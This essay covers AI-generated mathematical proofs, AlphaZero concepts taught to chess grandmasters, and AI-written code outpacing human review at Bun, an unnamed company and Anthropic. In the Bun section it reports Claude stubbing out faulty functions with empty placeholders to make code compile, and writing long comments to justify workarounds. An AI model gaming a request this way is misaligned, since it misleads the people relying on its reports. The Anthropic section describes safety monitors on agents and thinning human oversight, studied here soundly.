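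In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem had to accept a change in what "proof" means. He held that a traditional proof is convincing, can in principle be written out formally, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and check all of it. A crucial part of Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable. People believed that part because a computer run had succeeded, and Tymoczko regarded this as experimental evidence.

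Tymoczko illustrated the danger with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius called Simon proves many results in ways the others can follow, then announces results whose proofs are too long for them. They accept these too, and "Simon says" becomes a standard step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people might have better grounds for trusting the computer.

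The philosopher Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. Later work also reduced the experimental part. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean, so mathematicians no longer had to trust a special program for colouring maps.

OpenAI's model looks much like Simon, but mathematicians don't have to take its proofs on trust, and Lean deserves more confidence than the 1976 program did. Their difficulty is nearly the reverse of the one Tymoczko described. Appel and Haken could explain at a blackboard why checking their cases would settle the question, but people couldn't survey the long check of each case. A specialist can survey the 166 pages of OpenAI's proof in a few weeks, but she can't easily get from them a similar explanation of why the proof works.

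### Proof digestion

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, released a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They mainly argued that AI companies treat solved problems as a score, while mathematicians value them as a route to understanding. M. Levent Doğan notes in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that more than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September.

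*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports the reasoning in full. Famous problems served as landmarks because solving one usually meant that somebody had found a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then gave talks about the solution, argued over it and simplified it, until graduate students and sometimes undergraduates could learn it from a textbook. Some ideas took decades or centuries to become common tools. If AI companies race to settle true-or-false questions, a solved problem no longer indicates that anyone has had an idea. The statement also criticizes announcements so rushed that nobody had time to write the work up properly, identify what was new or credit earlier research.

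Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the statement on his blog. He uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of turning a proof into something other people can understand and use. It comes after finding and checking the proof. Until recently, people had little reason to treat it as a separate job, because a mathematician who spent seven years finding a proof had usually digested much of it by the time she finished.

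The test of understanding for the flood plan also applies to the Navier–Stokes proof. Someone who understands the proof should be able to say which step fails without the outside force, or why viscosity doesn't stop the vortex from shrinking. OpenAI's announcement gives a first sketch of the solution, including the spiralling vortex and the cancelling terms, but a reader who follows it is still far from knowing why the terms cancel.

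By that test, mathematicians had not got far in digesting the proof by the autumn of 2026. NPR reported in late September that the paper was taking weeks to untangle, and Hindustan Times reported at the end of October that mathematicians were still trying to follow it. OpenAI set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, to help review and explain new results. But it said the group would not advise on how fast the company pursues them.

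### Hundreds of results in a day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which deal with 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through OpenAI's claims four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The company says its model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 per cent. It had tried some 4,000 problems in all. Each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so this time OpenAI didn't need 10,000 agents.

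Complete Lean certificates came with 42 per cent of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also point out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements take much more work to check than others. One of the most striking results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can read it quickly.

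Other results depend on one another. The model's 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed by early October. Hardwig's physicists also relied on work they hadn't checked, but a colleague had done each part of it. With the model's proofs, a reader could follow the references from one manuscript to the next without reaching anything that a person had understood.

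People did start to digest some of these proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes efforts to understand one of the biggest, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* and earlier posts on his blog. The conjecture concerns large systems of simple equations. It holds that finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent of the equations can be intractably hard, even if some assignment of values satisfies 99 per cent. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She spent nearly all her time for several weeks on the AI's proof, working with GPT-6 Astra and other leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture.

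In November she gave a three-hour public lecture to nearly 200 people. She explained where earlier attempts had got stuck, the new construction the AI had found, and how it got past the obstacle. She ran out of time before she could show why the construction works. This is digestion, and it happened fairly quickly, but it took some of the best-qualified people in the world.

If each of the 372 problems needed five specialists for four weeks, the work would take about 140 person-years, which is not much for a profession with tens of thousands of members. Mathematicians could digest the October release in a year or two if they wanted to and if no more results arrived. But on 26 October OpenAI announced three more, including a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Aaronson, who calls the episode the "Mathocalypse", wonders when, if ever,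 there will be time to digest it all.

### The Yang–Mills proof that outsiders can't see

One of the three results announced on 26 October concerns Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium problem. Physicists use the theory to describe the fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments. Mathematicians want a proof that the theory is logically sound, or "exists". The full prize problem also asks for a proof that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above empty space.

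OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, in a 1,147-page manuscript it has not released. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the manuscript, and wants to be convinced first that the proof is correct. This caution is reasonable after the confusion over Navier–Stokes, but it doesn't address critics' complaints about rushed announcements, because OpenAI has already announced the result. Until the committee releases the proof, everyone else has to judge the claim by OpenAI's track record, much as the Martians judged Simon by his.

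### Does it matter if nobody understands a proof?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In his response in Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups is a celebrated human achievement, yet it takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never studied, so he sees a machine-made theorem with a formal proof as an addition to their tools. He also compares the loss of understanding to the loss of the skill of finding longitude at sea, which he says nobody misses now that ships have GPS.

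Nguyen is right about using theorems, and Aaronson himself is an example. In November a start-up using an internal version of Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had checked and understood it. He remarked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Someone who only needs to know whether a certain kind of quantum speed-up is possible can rely on the result without understanding the proof.

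The comparison with GPS is weaker. Sailors don't understand GPS, but engineers do, and a sailor finds out quickly if it gets her position badly wrong. Someone understands each part of the classification of finite simple groups, as with the coffee trade.

By contrast, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. This view has practical consequences here. Engineers will not redesign a wing because they learn that a carefully chosen force can break the equations. But Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes could provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and lift. If he is right, most of the problem's usefulness lay in what people expected to learn while solving it.

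Doğan agrees with the medallists about what mathematics is for, but doesn't blame AI for the shortage of understanding. He objects that universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced, and finds it strange to complain when a machine becomes very good at producing them. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) reports using AI to understand ideas that interest him, as well as to prove and formalise theorems. A model that can write a baffling proof may also be able to answer questions about it, as GPT-6 Astra did for Moshkovitz. Researchers have also had some success teaching chess grandmasters ideas from a machine.

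All of this depends on having people who can ask good questions. Baker says he is describing the value of AI to him at his stage of his career. Moshkovitz could make sense of the Unique Games proof because she had spent about 17 years trying unsuccessfully to find one. The medallists point out in their statement that teachers set problems mainly so that students develop the ability to do research. If students stop working on problems that a machine can solve in three hours, the next generation may have excellent proofs but nobody with the experience to understand them. This seems a more serious worry than the loss of prizes or prestige, and the comparison with GPS doesn't address it.

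### Plans have no official statement

Mathematicians could rely on Lean because somebody had defined success in a few precise lines 26 years before anyone achieved it. A council that wants a flood defence has nothing comparable. It could ask for a formal proof, checked by Lean, that no water will come over the walls in any flood below a certain height, given a mathematical model of the river, the sea and the barrier. But somebody would still have to decide whether the model describes the real river, whether the barrier's motors will start on a freezing night and whether to consider the town across the estuary. If experts could overlook an outside force in a problem they had studied for decades, a council will probably overlook something too. Unlike a proved theorem, a flood plan can also go out of date.

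A gap like the one between the proof and the paper would also be more dangerous in a plan. The paper and the code give different arguments for the Navier–Stokes result, but that doesn't affect whether it is true. Councillors, however, would use the written reasons to decide how to run the barrier. Suppose the report says the walls can be low because the meadow upstream takes the peak of the flood, but the design that passed the check relies on closing the barrier two hours before high tide. Either method might keep the city dry. Later, the harbour company asks the council to close the barrier an hour later so that more ships can get in. The councillors agree because the report says the meadow takes the peak of the flood, and the low walls may no longer be enough to protect the city.

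## AlphaZero and the grandmasters: teaching people what a machine knows

Mathematicians trying to understand OpenAI's proof had a written argument to start from. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, and its moves come with no explanation. Given only the rules of chess, it learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The team first described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

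Chess players have learned from programs for decades, usually by asking for the best move and then working out why it is good. But people who do this tend to look for reasons they already know. The researchers therefore started with AlphaZero's internal activity and asked what it meant only later.

### Finding an idea inside the network

AlphaZero has two main parts. Given a position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and selects the line of play it rates best.

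For each position they studied, the researchers compared the line that the search preferred with lines that it rated lower. After every move in a line, they recorded the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They then looked for weights that would give the preferred line a higher total than the rejected one at every step:

total = *w*₁ × *z*₁ + *w*₂ × *z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *z*ₙ

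The *z*'s are the network's numbers and the *w*'s are the weights. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the preferred line should have the lower total instead. Many sets of weights may fit, so the method picks the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero.

Suppose the network had only three numbers, and that at some point they are 4, 2 and 7 in the preferred line and 4, 5 and 3 in the rejected one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 give the preferred line a total of 7 and the rejected line 3, so perhaps the third number tracks the idea behind the plan. But weights of 0, −1 and 0 give −2 and −5, which fits just as well. One of the layers that the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers, so many sets of weights could fit by coincidence. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones, including some that branch off a move or two later, eliminates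 many of these coincidences.

The researchers wanted to avoid finding ideas that every club player knows, so they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent of the available points in a match between them.

The method assumes that an idea corresponds to a single weighted total, so it will miss any idea the network represents in a more complicated way. A set of weights can also separate good lines from bad ones even if the weights are unrelated to why AlphaZero chose between them.

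### Which ideas were teachable and new

Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that a pupil could learn and use, so they tried each one on a weaker network first. For each idea, they collected positions in which the same weights separated the preferred line of play from the rejected one. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

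The pupil learned much more from these examples than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, it played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. However, the teachability stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and these results cover only the rest.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each candidate's weights from patterns in the network's activity, first on grandmasters' games and then on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 would survive both filters.

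An idea counts as "new" here if it doesn't appear in the games people have played. A grandmaster may often have thought of such an idea and rejected it as too risky, but the record of her games won't show this. The researchers also accept that a new idea may be a combination of old ones, and that any description in words will make it sound familiar.

Independent research gives some reason to expect unfamiliar ideas in a strong chess program. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network even though it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers,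 but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. People may therefore have the fewest words for what the model computes just before it chooses a move. But this doesn't prove that the model has useful new concepts.

### Giving up the queen

In one of the puzzles, White must decide early in the game where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose a square near the middle of the board, following the usual advice to bring pieces into play and control the centre. AlphaZero chose a square further along the same diagonal, where Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn one square. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster picked.

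The detour gets Black to move a pawn that had been part of the king's shelter, though it looks wasted because it gives Black a free move. The position is otherwise the same as the one after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play.

A few moves later AlphaZero lets Black take its queen and gets a knight and a bishop in return. A queen is conventionally worth 9 points and a knight and a bishop 6 together, so this is normally a terrible trade. Players sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate win, but here White keeps bringing out its other pieces. With the black pawn on its new square, Black's king is exposed enough for White to have the better game. If the pawn were still on its starting square, White would be losing.

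Someone who knows this understands the plan, because she can say how it would turn out without the pawn move. The players also saw lines from the search that chose the move, so they didn't have to rely on an explanation that another system had written to satisfy them.

A second puzzle illustrates the same concept. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push and sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that the queen move stops a black knight from advancing, protects another point in White's position and supports the later pawn push. The grandmaster called the push "not natural".

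It is hard to say what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that both exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains and to prevent the opponent's own plans, but that could describe a lot of good chess. They also tested for statistical links with concepts people had already labelled, and found them for gaining space and recapturing pieces. They admit it isn't obvious what makes this a single concept. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

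### The grandmasters' scores

All four players had held world championship titles, and they ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of players worldwide. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

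| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. (The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16, but a score of 7 out of 15 makes the gain 9 points.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

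The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call the gain statistically significant and report a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted the average) of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times its standard error. But 0.12 seems too small given the article's own counts. If scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error. A gain that large would still be unusual by chance alone, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported figure suggests.

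The players made encouraging comments, describing ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They also found the positions very complicated. People can admire a move without being able to find the next one like it, so the new puzzles are better evidence of learning than the players' praise. The puzzles tested whether the players could use an idea in a position they hadn't studied.

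### What else the players may have learned

The network pupil was compared with a control that had the same training on random positions, but the article describes no such control for the grandmasters. An alternative explanation for their improvement is that a few hours with AlphaZero's solutions taught them to consider stranger moves in general. The researchers raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for surprising ideas all the time. This is plausible, but the players found only a quarter of the moves at first, so a hint that ordinary moves were usually wrong may have helped them.

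A larger study could test whether the concepts themselves caused the improvement by giving half the players AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions that have no concept in common. If both groups improved equally, the particular concepts wouldn't explain the gain. Giving several players the same concept would also show whether differences in improvement came from the players or the concepts. The article describes no later test, so nobody knows whether the players still remembered the ideas a month afterwards or used them in a tournament.

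A new idea may also be less useful to a person than to AlphaZero. The queen sacrifice pays off only if White plays the rest of the game well without a queen. AlphaZero can calculate what to do next, while a person who has understood the idea may still go wrong ten moves later and lose. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero aims for the best possible play, whereas people take advantage of an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. An overseer who adopts a machine's plan needs to know both why it works and whether her staff can carry it out.

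The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. This would be a clear improvement, because a grandmaster who doubts that the black pawn matters could put it back, play the sacrifice anyway and watch what goes wrong.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go professionals have been learning from machines for longer and without a curriculum. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu* recounts that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that the commentators took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* reports AlphaGo's estimate that one person in ten thousand would have thought of the move. The estimate was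 the same for a move by Lee that AlphaGo was unprepared for.

Lee ended his career after the rise of AI, but according to SMARTmania other professionals began to play better. Better results don't measure how much they understood, because a professional can memorise a program's opening moves and do well with them until an opponent plays something unexpected. In chess, Delo's *Ko umetna inteligenca postane znanstvenik* says that Magnus Carlsen reportedly improved a great deal after studying AlphaZero's games, and began pushing the pawns at the edge of the board and using his rooks earlier. According to the article, he learned what to aim for without reconstructing the logic behind AlphaZero's aims.

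A player who only imitates a machine can also copy its mistakes. Researchers have found a weakness in strong Go programs that people could learn to exploit, so a long winning record doesn't prove that play nobody understands is sound. The chess study wouldn't have caught a copied mistake, because it counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

### From chess to laboratories and councils

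In 2018 Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, showed that popular ways of interpreting neural networks didn't explain how they worked. She then decided to teach people at least some of a network's knowledge instead of trying to describe the whole network. This account comes from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. 72news.ru summarised an extract that MIT Technology Review published in November 2026.

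Kim borrowed the "zone of proximal development" from educational psychology, where it means what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The study used champions because Schut and colleagues suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge would be close enough to AlphaZero's ideas to learn them with help. If so, the method can help a few experts understand a machine, but everyone else will still have to trust those experts. That would be a real improvement on trusting the machine, because other experts could question them.

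The researchers could also choose what to teach. They discarded nearly all their candidate concepts and kept those that a weaker network could learn, but the grandmasters still made no progress on 5 of the 13 concepts. Someone who has to approve a plan can't limit it to the parts that can be taught.

72news.ru reports that Kim sees no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles in science. She also doubts that scientists would be satisfied with solving problems by a method they couldn't explain to colleagues. The second worry seems more serious, since some sciences can produce something like puzzles. A company whose model predicts which molecules will bind to a protein could show its chemists some of the predictions, then ask them to make their own for new molecules. It could mark the chemists' answers by experiment, which is better than marking them by agreement with the machine, as the chess study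 did.

But a chemist who does well on this test may have learned only to judge well, without being able to explain her judgements. Her colleagues would then depend on her much as she had depended on the model, adding a link to Hardwig's chain of trust, because they could examine her reasons only if she could state them. Some of the grandmasters' comments did give reasons, so this kind of practice may be a first step towards an explanation, but someone would still have to work out the explanation itself.

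Policy offers fewer examples to learn from, and it takes longer to find out whether each decision was a good one. A city could use a simulator to show its engineers when an AI system would close the flood barrier in each of a hundred storms, then test them on new storms. This might teach them to anticipate the system. It couldn't teach them whether the system was right to protect the city by putting the town across the estuary at greater risk, because no score in the simulator would settle that. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because everyone agreed that the aim was to win.

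The Living Library's description of Huckins's book raises the question of whether people should still seek understanding if prediction alone can improve lives. AI systems that scientists don't fully understand have already helped design drug candidates and helped paralysed people speak again. Nobody should withhold such benefits until scientists fully understand the systems. But understanding also allows people to notice when a prediction no longer applies. Kim considers the work urgent, even though she can't promise that scientists will gain anything from the most complex models.

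According to 72news.ru, Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He finds this completely unacceptable, because the purpose of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He proposes using tools, possibly neural networks themselves, to break a solution into pieces small enough for people to follow.

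Breaking the material into small pieces would make each one easier to learn and let many people share the work. But somebody would still have to understand how the pieces fit together. A physicist could understand each of a thousand pieces and still not know how changing the first would affect the result.

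## Software written faster than people can read it

The grandmasters spent hours on a few dozen positions, and nobody had to act on what they learned. Programmers who work with AI often have to decide within days whether to put its code into a product that other people rely on. In May 2026 one programmer approved a change of about a million lines.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers have to specify when a program should free memory it no longer needs. Bun sometimes leaked memory or crashed because a programmer had forgotten to free memory or had freed it twice. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before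 the program can run.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig code, excluding comments, into Rust. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Claude took 11 days and cost around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in reporting a success, but he is open about what went wrong.

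He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. Then he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote or fixed code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

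The first full translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which satisfied his request as worded. It also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later both problems had stopped.

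Sumner relied most on Bun's existing tests. Each test runs part of the program and checks the result against the expected one. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one Linux system, the tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. Once every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked by hand that the tests were really running, Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun.

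He also tried commands himself and checked whether the reviewing copies were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions. He read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original, but he doesn't say how much or how he chose it, so nobody can use his reading to estimate how many mistakes remained.

Sumner could not have read all the code in time. A careful reviewer who gets through 200 to 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 to 2,680 hours, or 33 to 67 forty-hour weeks, to read the original 535,496 lines. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take her 63 to 126 weeks. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take her at least three hours to read.

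### What the tests could replace

Tests can replace reading the code when somebody has already worked out what a program should do and written it down. The Bun port was a favourable case because it had to behave like the old version, and developers had spent years turning that behaviour into tests. A new feature starts with no tests. If an AI system writes both the feature and its tests from the same misunderstanding, the feature will pass them despite being wrong.

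Even Bun's tests missed some faults. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all of which his team has fixed. One came from a line that checked a number and, while computing it, added a file to a list that Bun needs to update a web page as its developer edits it. In Zig the line always runs, but the Rust compiler leaves the nearly identical line out of the version that users get. Page updates then failed in some projects, though they worked in the version that programmers use to find faults. A reviewer who knew only Zig would probably have approved the Rust line.

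Another fault was easier to see. Claude had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed on some real projects that had more. A comment beside the value described it as a stand-in, so anyone who read that line would have known it was unfinished. The tests evidently never used enough filenames to reach the limit.

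Sometimes a test failed because the new version was better. One test expected Bun to give an error when it read data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version used less memory and read the data without trouble. A person had to know something about why the test existed to recognise that this failure was harmless.

A test covers only the cases somebody chose, whereas a formal proof, like the one for Navier–Stokes, would cover every case in its statement. But nobody has a formal statement of everything Bun should do. After the merge, Sumner's team extended the tests to Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. They ran the parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to around 15 proposed fixes.

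The port looks like a success, judging by its results. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5 per cent faster. It has been part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed its inclusion by searching his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files.

Sumner also asked for a literal translation, so that anyone on his team who understood the Zig would understand the Rust. This was sensible, but it worked only because people already understood the original. The team plans to rewrite the Rust gradually in a more natural style. If Claude does most of that work too, the code will slowly stop resembling anything a person wrote.

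### A company that doubled its output

Few engineers know a program as well as Sumner knows Bun. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed mid-sized commercial software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

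The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To allow for this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level, with most of the increase coming with continued use rather than at the start.

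The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The table shows how review changed over the study.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
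| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests was growing. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the "before" figures describe early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that somebody commented on rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before but still falling far behind the growth in pull requests.

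Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month, though they took about 20 per cent longer to merge after that review. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have taken less care over AI-written code than over their colleagues' code. They reviewed a smaller share of all code, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of it.

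### Did the code get worse?

During the study, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems. A high merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality when a company has made merging easier, and towards the end of the study this company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

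The size of AI's effect on output is uncertain too, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. Estimates of the average gain after adoption from other methods range from 14 to 42 per cent, and one of them wasn't statistically significant. The company also had many new projects and no limits on its spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

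The stable revert rate could mean that the missing human reviews had been catching very little, or that AI reviewers caught the same faults. But human review also spreads knowledge, because at least one person besides the author learns what the change does and why. The study doesn't measure how well the company's engineers still understood their product, and they could have lost much of that understanding without any change in the revert rate.

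Public projects show a similar pattern with more variation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, roughly the same as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate for a group the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent. It was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so colleagues were already reviewing this group's work less often than other people's before the group had agents.

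*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in the open-source projects it studied closed without any explicit review. More worryingly, people who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for changes made without AI. Reviewers may have judged these contributors' AI-assisted changes to be simple, but they are the people least likely to notice when a change rests on a mistake about how the program works.

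When people do review AI-written code, they may find it harder work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, though reviewers left about 9 per cent more comments on AI-written code.

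### How much supervision is left at Anthropic

AI companies use their own tools heavily, so they may show what other firms will look like in a year or two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90 per cent or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

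These figures measure who wrote the code but don't measure how closely anyone read it. Anthropic says that engineers direct and review Claude's work, and that an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read the same share of it at the same speed. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. One employee, describing days when everything breaks, wrote, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

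Anthropic has since published a broader measure that covers research as well as code. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and "collaborates", one level down, when it does large parts of the work under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached one of these two levels. None of it was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that full autonomy would mean AI found the problem, solved it and deployed the solution without human involvement.

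Every task that Claude "leads" has a human supervisor, but that definition of leading would fit both an engineer who reads every line and one who glances at the final result. Anthropic reports that around 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those went to a person. Anthropic designed these checks to catch dangerous behaviour, so they can't replace an engineer who knows whether the research makes sense.

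METR, an outside research organisation, examined Anthropic's account by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and that researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant.

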